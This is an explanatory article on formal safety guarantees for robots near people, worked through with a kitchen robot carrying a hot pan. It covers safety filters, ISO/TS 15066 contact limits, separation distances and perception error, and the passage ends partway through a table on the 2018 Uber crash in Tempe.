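# Formal safety guarantees for robots that intervene before harm, and what they leave out

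## What a robot's safety guarantee says

A robot's safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that the robot will stay out of situations its designer has declared unacceptable. It often applies to a layer of software between the program that directs the task and the motors. That layer checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any that would lead to one of those situations. Engineers have built such layers for cars, drones, walking robots and robot arms that share a room with people.

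Leslie Lamport introduced the notion of safety for computer programs in 1977. It amounts to requiring that bad things do not happen. In the 1940s, Nagumo had worked out the conditions under which a moving system that starts inside a region stays inside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this history and combine the two ideas. The bad things are whatever lies outside the region, and a system is safe if it never leaves. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, define physical safety in much the same way, as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment. They credit decades of progress to how general and concise that definition is.

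*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) adopts the machinery-safety definition of harm as physical injury or damage to a person's health. Damage to property is separate and needs its own name. A safety guarantee refers to a region in a space of numbers, so somebody has to decide which region represents which injury.

### A robot in a kitchen

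As an example, an arm on a wheeled base is carrying a hot pan along a narrow kitchen aisle towards a person standing at the counter. The arm's moving mass is 20 kg, and the pan and its contents add a payload of 2 kg. The base drives at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its reaction time, from a sensor reading to the brakes starting to take effect, is 0.1 s. These are round figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not taken from a product's data sheet.

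The *state* is the list of numbers the designer chose to describe the robot and its surroundings at one instant. A full list would include the joint angles, the positions of the base and the person, and much more, but two numbers are enough to start with: the gap d between the person and the pan, which the gripper holds out in front, and the speed v at which the base closes that gap. An *action* is a command to the motors, here to speed up or brake. The *action limits* are the bounds on those commands. This base can brake at no more than 2 m/s². The *motion model* is the rule that takes a state and an action and gives the next state. Here, the gap shrinks at speed v, v changes at the commanded rate, and the person stands still.

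The designer decides which states count as failures, and these form the *failure set*. For the kitchen robot, let it be contact, meaning every state with d ≤ 0. The mathematics does not test whether that was a good choice. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the complement, the "constraint set" in which the system must remain, and defines it by whatever specifications the designer wants, such as collision avoidance, lane keeping or a speed limit. Because the kitchen robot's state includes only d and v, a pan at 200 °C and a pan straight from the cupboard are the same state when d and v are the same.

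### Why the unsafe set is larger than the failure set

Suppose the pan is 10 cm from the person and the base is moving at 1 m/s. The robot has not touched anyone, so the state lies outside the failure set. But the base covers those 10 cm within its reaction time and arrives at full speed. Even if it braked immediately, it would still be moving at about 0.77 m/s after 10 cm. The aisle leaves no room to steer, so no command can prevent the collision.

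States like this one, together with the failure set itself, make up the *unsafe set*: the states from which the robot will enter the failure set whatever it does. For a robot that closes the gap at speed v, the unsafe set here is

d ≤ 0.1 v + v²/4

where the first term is the distance covered during the reaction time and the second is the braking distance, v² divided by twice the deceleration. At 1 m/s this comes to 10 cm plus 25 cm, so the robot needs more than 35 cm. At half that speed it needs a little over 11 cm. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same case with a robot and a wall, leaving out the reaction time. The established name for the states in between, free of collision now but already past saving, is "inevitable collision states".

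A *safe set* is a set of states outside the failure set in which the robot can stay forever by some choice of allowed actions. The largest one for this robot is everything outside the unsafe set. A designer may prefer a smaller one, for example by adding 20 cm of margin to the formula. A plain clearance rule such as "stay at least 50 cm away" does not define a safe set, because a robot at exactly 50 cm and approaching at 1 m/s satisfies the rule now but cannot avoid breaking it the next instant. The states that satisfy the rule lack *forward invariance*, the property that a system that starts in a set never leaves it.

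Papers use "safe" and "unsafe" in different ways, which matters when judging a claim. Sinha and colleagues use "unsafe subset" for the failure set alone, without the states that lead to it. Ames and colleagues use "safe set" for the region the designer wants the robot to stay in, before anyone has shown that it can.

If two numbers describe a robot's state, the safe set can be calculated with school physics. For robots whose state takes more numbers, engineers rely mostly on two families of methods. *Reachability analysis* computes the unsafe set, and *control barrier functions* prove that a set is safe using a condition on each state.

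### The filter and the form of its guarantee

A *safety filter* is the component that does the checking while the robot runs. Wang and colleagues break it into a monitor, which decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, a *fallback*, which is the action or policy that keeps the robot in the safe set, and a scheme for intervening when the monitor objects. On the kitchen robot the fallback is full braking in a straight line. In every control cycle the task program proposes a command, for example to carry on at 1 m/s. The monitor predicts the state that would follow and works out whether full braking would still stop the robot short of the person from there. If it would, the command goes through untouched. If not, the filter brakes, which at 1 m/s happens just before the gap closes to 35 cm. (Some filters do not switch to the fallback but look for the smallest change to the command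 that passes the check.)

The proof that this works is an induction. The robot starts in a state from which the fallback succeeds. The filter lets a command through only if it leads to another such state. When it blocks a command, the fallback runs instead, and a fallback that succeeds from here also succeeds from the next state along its own path. So the robot is never in a state from which the fallback fails. Written out with its premises, the guarantee reads:

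*If the motion model holds, the estimate of the state is correct, the robot starts in the safe set and the fallback works, then the robot never enters the failure set.*

The guarantee does not depend on the task program, which can be a neural network that nobody understands or a person with a joystick. This is a large part of why engineers like filters. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that the theorem also holds for any fallback, even a poor one, as long as the monitor can accurately predict whether that fallback will succeed. But a poor fallback restricts the robot's movement more. If the designer limits braking to 1 m/s² to keep the oil in the pan, the robot needs 60 cm to stop from full speed instead of 35, so the filter will intervene earlier and more often.

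The guarantee therefore depends on its premises, which are easy to assume without noticing. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) reduces the pattern to a deliberately empty theorem: if we assume that a controller exists which keeps the system safe, then the system is safe. Kim then applies it to a cart that is touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light. The cart is safe by assumption, even though no brake with a finite limit could prevent the collision. The remedy is to show that every state in the claimed safe set has an action, within the true action limits, that satisfies the safety condition.

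Wang and colleagues built filters for a simulated race car from two standard hand-derived certificates, functions meant to prove that a set of states is safe. The car stayed safe in 68% of trials with one certificate, which covered only the edge of the track although the specification also limited speed and turning rate. It stayed safe in 86% of trials with the other, which combined several conditions with no assurance that the combination was still valid.

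Even if all four premises hold, the guarantee does not rule out harm, which it never mentions. In the kitchen example, the person stands still, the sensors are right, the filter brakes on time and the pan stops just short of contact. Under a deceleration of 2 m/s², the oil's surface settles at a slope of about 12 degrees even without sloshing, rising on the side facing the person. If hot oil goes over the rim, it burns the person, but the theorem still holds because d never reached zero. Conversely, a robot that brushes a sleeve at walking-frame speed has entered the failure set but may have hurt nobody.

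### From injury to intervention

The international machinery standard ISO 12100, as Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, summarise it, traces harm back through two steps. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to it, and harm is the injury that may result. To build a filter, an engineer has to carry this down to something a computer can evaluate many times a second:

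1. Injury: the designer lists what the robot must not do to people, here bruises from the arm and burns from the pan. The link breaks when an injury never makes the list.
2. Measurable limit: a force, a pressure, a temperature or a distance stands in for the injury. The link breaks when the limit comes from tests on other body parts, or on sturdier people, than the ones the robot meets.
3. Predicate or cost: the limit becomes a *predicate*, a condition that is true or false of a state ("the gripper is within 10 cm of a person"), or a *cost*, a number that the robot should keep low. The link breaks when the formula leaves out a case that the limit was meant to cover.
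4. Sensed estimate: cameras and other sensors supply the numbers that go into the formula. The link breaks when a cupboard door hides the person, or when a reading is 0.2 s older than the filter assumes and the pan is really 20 cm closer.
5. Motion model: the filter predicts what follows from each action. The link breaks when the person steps forward, or when a wet floor halves the braking and the robot needs 60 cm after all.
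6. Intervention: the filter replaces the command. The link breaks when no allowed command satisfies the condition, or when the replacement is itself dangerous.

The *safety representation* is the formal stand-in for harm that the robot checks. It consists of a set, predicate, cost or learned classifier, together with the model that predicts it.

Most of the control literature is about the last three links. The failures that Pagliarani and colleagues list for active safety systems belong there: lost observability, wrong predictions of human motion, mismatched models, delayed feedback, and filters that find no feasible answer in time. Engineers can look for these failures, since a slipping wheel or a late reading leaves a trace in the logs. An omission in an earlier link leaves no trace, because the filter has nothing to compare against. Obi and colleagues write that checks of this kind catch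 what the engineer thought to check for, and that their structure prevents them from catching anything else. A home contains many hazards that an engineer could miss. Sinha and colleagues mention a blanket on a space heater and an uncut blueberry handed to a one-year-old, and consider a full list infeasible. The pan is a thermal hazard, and Pagliarani and colleagues, who formalise safe contact in terms of mechanical load, state that such hazards need additional criteria.

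The intervention deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because people tend to assume that stopping is safe. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified component that halts a nuclear inspection robot when it comes too close to an obstacle, but notes that halting can leave the robot in an unsafe state, for instance if it stops somewhere hazardous. Some robots cannot stop just by switching off. In the conventional industrial cell that *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses as its reference, two monitored switches cut the power, and engineers know how to certify that. A humanoid in the same role has to keep its balance as it comes to a stop, using a control policy that nobody has certified. A sound fallback is also only one of the conditions a filter depends on. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh state estimates with justified error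 bounds, corrections the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

### Checking at run time and training under a constraint

A safety representation can also be used in training. A *policy* is the rule, now often a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A *constrained policy* learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. Sinha and colleagues list this method alongside barrier functions and reachability as a tool for the same formal problem. But a filter's guarantee covers every moment of every run that meets the premises, while a budget on expected cost limits only an average. If each contact costs one unit and the budget is one contact per thousand trips, a robot that hits somebody once in a thousand trips has stayed within it. After training, nothing checks individual actions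 unless someone adds a filter.

Kim calls policies that only lose reward for violations "safety-informed" at best, because a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Even a system that has succeeded in a million trials can fail on the next one if nobody has proved that it stays in the safe set.

Safety training is still useful, and many systems combine it with a filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the filter enforces the hard constraints and the learned policy pursues the task wherever it can. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that safety should still shape the policy early, because a filter that acts only at the boundary may intervene abruptly, or find no feasible correction, when the planner keeps proposing unsafe motion. A kitchen robot whose policy never learned to slow down near people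 will carry the pan up to the 35 cm line on every approach, and the filter will brake at full force each time, which could spill the oil.

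## Turning injury into a number the robot can check

So far, the kitchen robot's failure set has included contact at any speed. Factories allow people and robot arms to touch, but limit how hard. Industrial standards list a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body, which an engineer can convert into an energy limit and then a speed limit. With such a limit, the kitchen robot's designer could allow slow contact and count only faster contact as a failure.

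### Where the limits come from

The list first appeared in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The relevant part, *power and force limiting*, covers robots that may touch someone while moving.

The limits mark the onset of pain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of these limits, traces them to earlier recommendations by German accident insurers and to a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed a probe against 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which it began to hurt. They stopped when pain began, so their data do not show how much more force it takes to bruise skin or break a finger.

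The Mainz team pressed slowly, which engineers call *quasi-static* contact. The same kind of contact occurs when a robot traps a hand and keeps pushing. A *transient* contact is a knock that lasts less than half a second. Tissue tolerates more force for a short time, so the specification doubles the limits for transient contact, except on the skull, forehead and face. The hand's limit rises from 140 N to 280 N. Some impact research supports the doubling, but the Mainz team did not measure the 280 N limit on its volunteers.

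In 2025 the content of the 2016 document moved into ISO 10218-2, the main standard for installing industrial robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), limiting power and force is now mandatory, while the table of pain thresholds is in an informative annex, which is guidance. Zanella and colleagues found that the limits themselves hadn't changed, so research on the 2016 document still applies. They also note that under the new edition only an application, not a robot, can count as collaborative. This distinction matters because an arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may hurt someone when it is holding a pan.

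ISO (2025) excludes places that the public or non-working adults can access, so it does not cover a private kitchen. The designer of the kitchen robot can still use the numbers, but would be applying them to children and frail people, whom the Mainz study did not test.

### From a force to a speed

A robot cannot check the force of a collision beforehand, but it can check its own speed. To relate force to speed, the specification models the collision as two masses and a spring. The robot is a mass m_robot moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_human at rest but free to move away, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k.

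A spring under force F stores the energy F²/(2k). If F is the maximum permitted force, this is the most energy the tissue may absorb. When the robot hits, it slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. At that moment the spring is at its tightest and the force peaks. Momentum is conserved, which fixes the common speed at m_robot v/(m_robot + m_human). The kinetic energy that has gone into the spring by then is ½μv², where

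μ = 1/(1/m_human + 1/m_robot)

is the *reduced mass* of the pair. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/(2k) gives the speed limit:

v_max = F/√(μk)

The specification calculates the robot's mass by adding the payload to half the mass of its moving parts. The kitchen robot's arm has 20 kg of moving mass and carries 2 kg, so m_robot is 12 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the values for the body. A hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg, and a chest has 25 N/mm and 40 kg. Both have a force limit of 140 N, or 280 N for a knock. For the hand, μ is 0.57 kg and the speed limit is 1.35 m/s. For the chest, μ is 9.2 kg and the speed limit is 0.58 m/s. The robot's normal speed of 1 m/s is therefore within the limit for a knock to the hand but above the limit for the chest.

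The hand gets the higher speed limit because it is light and is pushed out of the way. At 1.35 m/s the robot carries about 11 J, but only 0.52 J of that goes into the hand. The robot's mass hardly affects this limit. Under this formula, even an infinitely heavy robot could hit a hand at 1.32 m/s. Mass matters more for the chest. The 12 kg figure describes the arm moving on a parked base, but when the base rolls, it is a moving part too. If the base weighs 60 kg, the robot counts as 42 kg and the chest limit drops to 0.39 m/s.

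The specification justifies its energy balance by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) calls that assumption highly conservative. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula does not need it, because the force peaks before any bounce begins. The formula still relies on the other assumptions, above all that the body part can move away.

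The speed limit also changes the unsafe set. Suppose the pan is cold and the designer counts only contact above a speed u as a failure. The robot then has to brake to u by the time it arrives, instead of to zero, and for v above u the unsafe set becomes

d ≤ 0.1 v + (v² − u²)/4

If the robot is moving at 1 m/s and may touch the chest at up to 0.58 m/s, it needs just under 27 cm of clearance instead of 35. After touching the person, it travels another 8 cm or so before it stops. That is tolerable if the person can step back, but if there is a counter behind them, the robot squeezes them against it.

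### One standard, several speeds

ISO/TS 15066 defines transient and quasi-static contact twice. The first definition separates them by whether the body part can recoil, and the second adds how long the contact lasts. In their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) looked at a case that fits neither type. A robot hits a hand that is resting against a wall, detects the collision and backs off at once. The hand cannot recoil, but the contact is short. This case is common because almost all collaborative robots now react this way.

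An engineer who classifies the knock by its duration treats it as transient and enters 0.6 kg for the hand. This gave speeds of 1.25 to 1.29 m/s for the four commercial arms in the study. An engineer who reasons that the wall holds the hand in place enters an infinite mass instead, which gave 0.28 to 0.40 m/s for the same arms. Under other readings, the engineer skips the formula and must measure the force, which can be compared with either 140 N or 280 N.

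Kirschner and colleagues then drove the arms into a device that imitates the stiffness of a body part and measures force. They left out the higher speeds for the hand because they expected forces above 500 N, the device's limit. At the speeds for an immovable hand, the formula predicted 280 N, and the device recorded between 228 and 427 N, depending on the robot and where in its reach contact occurred. For the back, the formula mostly overestimated the force, often by more than 100 N, and would slow the robot unnecessarily.

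They advise against calculating forces for this kind of contact and recommend measuring them. Measuring took about 50 minutes for one position and one body part, and would take more than five hours for three positions and two body parts. The measurements have to be repeated each time somebody changes the workplace, which in a kitchen includes moving a chair.

Zanella and colleagues find a related fault in how the specification handles trapped body parts. It lowers the permitted force to the quasi-static value but leaves the tabulated body mass in the formula, as if a trapped hand could still fly away. They propose an infinite body mass for this case, so that μ equals the robot's mass. For the kitchen robot, again at 12 kg, the choices give these speed limits in m/s:

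| Body region | Knock, free to recoil | Quasi-static force, tabulated body mass | Quasi-static force, body part cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Chest | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Face | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The correction barely affects the chest, which is too heavy to move much, but it cuts the limit for the hand by more than a factor of four. A person cooking has their hands on a counter most of the time, so 0.15 m/s is the appropriate design limit for this robot unless something reliably rules out trapping.

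### How heavy is the robot?

Half the moving mass plus the payload is a rule of thumb. The mass that a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's posture and on the direction of the blow. An outstretched arm is hard to push along its length and easy to push sideways. The more exact formula is

m_u = 1/(uᵀ Λ⁻¹ u)

where u is the direction of contact and Λ⁻¹ is a matrix, computed from the joint angles and the masses of the links, that describes how readily the gripper accelerates in each direction.

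Zanella and colleagues compared the rule of thumb with the exact formula on a model of the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, across its whole workspace. For contacts in which the body can recoil, the rule gave speed limits between 56% and 90% of the exact formula's average, depending on the body region. The rule is therefore usually cautious, but in some postures the real mass is larger than the rule's figure, and the permitted speed is too high.

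In experiments by Kirschner and colleagues, a more accurate mass did not improve the force prediction. For their Franka arm, the rule of thumb gave a mass of 5.5 kg and a permitted speed of 0.40 m/s against an immovable hand. The highest measured force was 289 N, close to the predicted 280 N. The exact formula gave 2.9 kg, which raised the permitted speed to 0.55 m/s, and the force rose to 413 N. The two-mass model contains no motors, whereas a real arm keeps pushing until it detects the collision and stops. A realistic model would also need the robot's contact sensitivity and braking distance. An engineer who refines only the mass may therefore remove a margin that offset the model's other errors.

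### Edges and points

All these limits apply only to blunt contact. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, note that the standards cover contact areas of 1 cm² or more and otherwise advise engineers to avoid edges and corners. A kitchen robot cannot avoid them, because pans have rims and its next job may involve a knife. In principle the pressure limit helps, since the permitted force is the permitted pressure times the contact area. Halving the area then halves the permitted speed, as Zanella and colleagues point out, but the area is hard to determine in advance.

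To find out when edges cause injury, the researchers dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg onto pig claws and chicken drumsticks lying on a fixed surface, 468 times. The weights ended in a wedge, a thin sheet or the corner of a tetrahedron. The corner cut pig skin at about 500 N on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 400 N. It cut chicken skin at about 78 N, well below the 140 N that the standard allows for pressing on a hand. Human skin probably falls between the two, because heat treatment at slaughter toughens the pigs' skin and chicken skin is thinner than the skin on the back of a hand.

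They conclude that impacts without open wounds seem feasible below 0.5 m/s, and up to 1 m/s for some masses. As a check, they had a robot push a screwdriver at 0.1 m/s and a circuit board at 0.2 m/s into pig claws held against a wall. In 29 successful contacts, they saw imprints but no cuts. However, the effective mass behind the tool was below 2 kg, and the kitchen robot's 12 kg is more than any mass used in the drop tests.

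Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, ran a similar experiment with pig feet that could swing away. One pendulum carried the foot and another, with an effective mass of 3 to 9 kg, represented the robot. Across 720 impacts, causing injury took more than twice the mass and speed needed in the tests with fixed claws. With the heavier of two simulated human arms, the corner still broke the skin in 63% of impacts at speeds up to 2 m/s, 32% up to 1 m/s and 17% up to 0.5 m/s. The wedge and the sheet caused no cuts up to 0.5 m/s.

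The speed at which the kitchen robot may hit a free hand, 1.35 m/s, is therefore in the range where edges often cut. The comparison is rough because even the lighter simulated arm weighed 2.6 kg, while the standard's figure for a hand is 0.6 kg. The tests were also repeated too few times for statistics, and dead tissue cannot show whether an imprint would have become a bruise.

### Too strict or too lax?

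Engineers complain, with some justification, that the limits make robots too slow. Pain begins before injury does, so Zanella and colleagues regard pain thresholds as a conservative criterion. Robots lose the most speed when they can't detect what they might hit. A robot that cannot distinguish a face from a shoulder has to assume a face, which limits the Panda to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if trapping is possible. If it could reliably detect the body region and whether the person can recoil, it could move more than ten times as fast near the arms or trunk, but the guarantee would then depend on that perception. If the person turned round, a Panda moving at the 1.8 m/s permitted for a shoulder would exceed the limit for a face about eightfold.

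In their paper on interpretations, Kirschner and colleagues object that a risk assessment needs the severity of an injury, which pain does not measure. There is little to replace pain as a measure. Existing research on injury energy comes mostly from cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, and much of it concerns severe damage such as skull fractures. Energy alone is also a poor guide to lesser harm, because a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same amount with very different results.

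The evidence suggests that the limits are too strict for blunt contact with the back and trunk in open space, but too lenient for hands against a hard surface and for contact with anything that has an edge. Scaling all the limits by the same factor would fix one problem but make the other worse.

### Controllers that enforce the limit

An engineer can enforce the limit by capping speed or energy. A speed cap fits easily into a safety filter, and Zanella and colleagues describe several such filters that use control barrier functions. But a cap on the gripper's speed doesn't account for the energy in the rest of the arm, where an elbow may be swinging while the gripper barely moves.

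Benzi and colleagues cap the energy with an *energy tank*, a number in the control software that limits how much energy the arm can gain. When the motors do work on the arm, the software subtracts that energy from the tank, and when they slow the arm down, it adds the energy back. If the tank reaches a set minimum, the software scales the command down. The arm gains exactly the energy the tank loses, so an arm that starts at rest can never have more kinetic energy than the tank initially held above the minimum. The proof doesn't require knowing the arm's masses. If somebody pushes the arm, the software subtracts that energy too, and once the tank is at its minimum, the software damps out the push.

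In simulation, their arm moved past a person's chest and then the shoulders. It stayed within energy limits of 1.6 and 2.5 J while exceeding the corresponding speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 m/s, which they take as a sign that the speed limits are conservative. Part of the extra speed comes from an uneven comparison, because they computed the chest's speed limit from 140 N, while its 1.6 J energy limit corresponds to 280 N. At 140 N, the energy limit would be 0.39 J. More convincingly, the arm had to slow to less than 0.37 m/s late in the same run, because the movement of its joints had already used up the energy budget. A speed cap of 0.37 m/s would have let it exceed the energy limit.

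In the simulation, the energy limit only increased. If the person turns and the nearest body region changes from shoulder to face, the limit drops instantly from 2.5 J to about 0.03 J, while the arm still has the energy the earlier limit allowed. No brake with finite force can remove the excess in time. Benzi and colleagues leave a proof for such switches to future work. Until one exists, a designer has to lower the limit before the face comes within reach.

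Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi raise the speed limit by reducing the robot's effective mass. Their controller measures the contact force and moves the arm as a lighter arm would move. In simulation, halving the effective mass shortened a task from 3.9 to 2.8 seconds compared with a standard controller. The method assumes error-free force measurements. A real robot's sensor and motors also need time to respond, and until they do, the arm hits the hand with its full mass.

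Zanella and colleagues warn that a robot within its total energy limit can still release that energy in a sudden burst, so some controllers also cap power, the rate at which energy is delivered. They also point out that, contrary to a common belief, *passivity* does not guarantee safety. A passive system generates no unbounded energy of its own, but it can still hurt someone if its tank starts with a very large amount of stored energy.

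### What a force limit cannot express

If the pan is hot again and touches a forearm at 1 cm/s with a force of 1 N, the robot satisfies every limit in the table, but the person is still burned. The severity of the burn depends on temperature and the duration of contact, and the speed formula includes neither. The robot's state still has no entry for temperature, and an ordinary camera could not measure it.

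Falls are missing for a different reason. The calculation ends when the tissue is most compressed, a fraction of a second after contact. A push to the chest at the permitted 0.58 m/s leaves the person and robot moving together at about 0.13 m/s, plus any speed the motors add before they stop. Most adults would take a step back, but an unsteady person might fall, and hitting the floor would injure them more than the push did. Oil spilled on the tiles can also cause a fall without the robot touching anyone.

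The limits also don't account for harm that builds up over time. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards do not address strain and overuse from sustained contact, as when a person and a robot carry something together. If the cook steadies the pan against the robot's pull every day, the cook's wrist can get steadily worse even if each pull stays below the pain threshold.

The kitchen robot therefore needs different rules for different surfaces. Where its bare arm might touch someone, a speed limit makes sense, set for the most sensitive body part within reach and assuming the person cannot move that part away. The hot pan must not touch anyone at any speed, so the robot has to keep it away from people.

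## Defining what counts as an obstacle

To enforce an instruction such as "keep the hot pan away from people", a safety filter needs a condition that it can evaluate from sensor data. The designer has to decide which things the rule applies to, what shape and speed the software assigns to each, and what distance counts as too close. These choices define the *obstacle predicate*, which is true whenever something the robot must avoid is closer than that distance.

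Suppose the software represents a person as an upright cylinder 60 cm wide. When the cook reaches sideways for the salt, the hand is about half a metre outside the cylinder, but the filter still measures the gap to the cylinder. The software can also get the robot's shape wrong. If it measures from the gripper and the pan sticks out 30 cm beyond it, a computed gap of 35 cm is really 5 cm. The designer therefore has to make the software enlarge the robot's shape whenever the robot picks something up.

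The rule can miss how objects are connected, even with every object in the right place. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never comes near the pitcher, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. If the cord belongs to a full kettle, the same mistake can scald someone.

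### The separation distance

The specification that lists the contact limits also has a rule for robots that must come to a stop before anyone reaches them. Engineers call this *speed and separation monitoring*. The robot has to start stopping once the gap to the person falls to

S = v_h (t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + s_b + C + Z

The first term, v_h(t_r + t_b), is how far a person walking at speed v_h can go during the robot's reaction time t_r and braking time t_b. The next two terms are the robot's reaction and braking distances as before, where v_r is its speed. C is the *intrusion distance*, which allows for a hand or foot that gets past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor registers it. Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

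The kitchen robot drives at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes for 0.5 s. With 10 cm each for intrusion and measurement, the distances in metres are:

| Term | Person at 1.6 m/s | Person at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel during 0.6 s | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Intrusion | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Measurement | 0.10 | 0.10 |
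| Total | 1.51 | 2.05 |

When the person stood still, the robot needed 35 cm. Most of the increase when the person moves comes from the distance they cover before the robot stops, so gentle braking adds more to the required distance than it did when they stood still. At the gentler 1 m/s², the robot takes 1.1 s to stop and the distance grows to 2.56 m.

The robot can also come closer by slowing down. At the normal braking rate, it can move at 0.61 m/s with a gap of 1 m and at 0.15 m/s with a gap of 50 cm. At 36 cm it has to stand still, because the two allowances and the person's travel during the reaction time use up the whole distance. Passing someone in a narrow aisle usually requires a smaller gap than that, so under this rule the robot has to wait until the person moves.

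### People who break the speed limit

The 1.6 m/s figure, a brisk walking pace, comes from ISO 13855, a standard for light curtains, laser scanners and other devices that detect people without touching them. A child running through the kitchen can easily reach 2.5 m/s, and at that speed the certified distance is 0.54 m too short.

Suppose the child starts running straight at the robot from 1.51 m away, and the sensors are accurate. The filter brakes on time and at full force, but after 0.47 s the child reaches the pan while it is still moving at 0.26 m/s. The theorem still holds because it assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, and the child runs faster than that. To cover the child, the designer can make the robot start braking at 2.05 m, or keep the distance at 1.51 m and limit the robot's speed to 0.70 m/s.

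The assumed speed appears even in research designed to break safety systems. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) simulates a worker who is rewarded for getting hurt. Every 0.2 s the worker makes one of 36 combinations of walking and bending movements, and the software checks whether the worker's arm could reach the robot, including around or behind barriers. A search algorithm looks for sequences of eight moves that end in contact above the force limits.

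Researchers tested a reward-guided search on six simulated workplaces, each with a deliberate flaw, and ran it ten times on each. It missed the flaw once in 60 runs, while a random search missed it seven times. In one case the virtual worker reached through an opening meant for feeding in parts. The method is good at finding errors in the shape of a barrier or detection zone, but the virtual worker always walks at 1.6 m/s, so the search can't show what happens when a real person runs.

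The separation rule only ensures that the robot has stopped by the time a person reaches it, so the hot pan can still burn them. Backing away doesn't prevent this either, because if the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, a person who keeps walking towards it at 1.6 m/s will catch up. If the failure set is contact with the pan and the person may do anything at all, the robot has no safe set. The designer has to assume that people do not walk into a stationary hot pan, or else change the hardware, for example by adding a lid and a heat shield.

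### Margins for perception error

So far the filter has known where the person is. In practice it has an estimate, and so it evaluates an estimated predicate. The usual way to make up for this is to assume that the error never exceeds a fixed bound, and to act on the worst situation that the reading allows. If the measured gap is d̂ and the true gap is never more than ε smaller, the filter brakes as soon as

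d̂ − ε ≤ S

where S now leaves out the measurement allowance, because ε does the same job. Until the filter brakes, the true gap is larger than S. In the table, ε is 10 cm.

The filter must also allow for errors in measured speed. If the robot may be driving 0.1 m/s faster than its sensors indicate, the filter has to use 1.1 m/s, which raises the total from 1.51 to 1.65 m. Engineers apply the same idea to control barrier functions by tightening the condition in proportion to the error bound, and they call such functions *measurement-robust*.

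The guarantee now depends on the error bound ε holding for every object in every reading. A bound that comes from testing rarely meets this requirement. If it holds for 99.9% of readings and the robot takes ten readings a second, the error exceeds the bound about once every 100 seconds on average. The bad readings will probably come in clusters, because the same steam or glare affects many in a row.

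A margin also helps only if the software has detected the object. If it has not detected the cook, there is no d̂ to subtract the margin from. Misclassification causes a similar problem if an object's class determines whether it counts as an obstacle or how fast the filter predicts it will move.

People can also be out of sight. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old outside a school in Santa Monica. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a queued car and crossed quickly in front of that car, with a large SUV standing just ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit, and braked before hitting the child, who reported minor injuries.

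A designer can allow for hidden people by treating every edge that blocks the sensors' view as if someone were about to step out from behind it. The kitchen robot would then have to keep the separation distance from the side of the fridge as well as from the cook. If it passes 50 cm from the edge, it has to slow to 0.15 m/s, whether or not anyone is there. Mirrors or a ceiling camera would let it go faster, but their errors would also need a bound.

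### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated the crash and reconstructed what the software had computed. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software reported no sensor faults during the trip. It had more trouble with what she was and where she was going:

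| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
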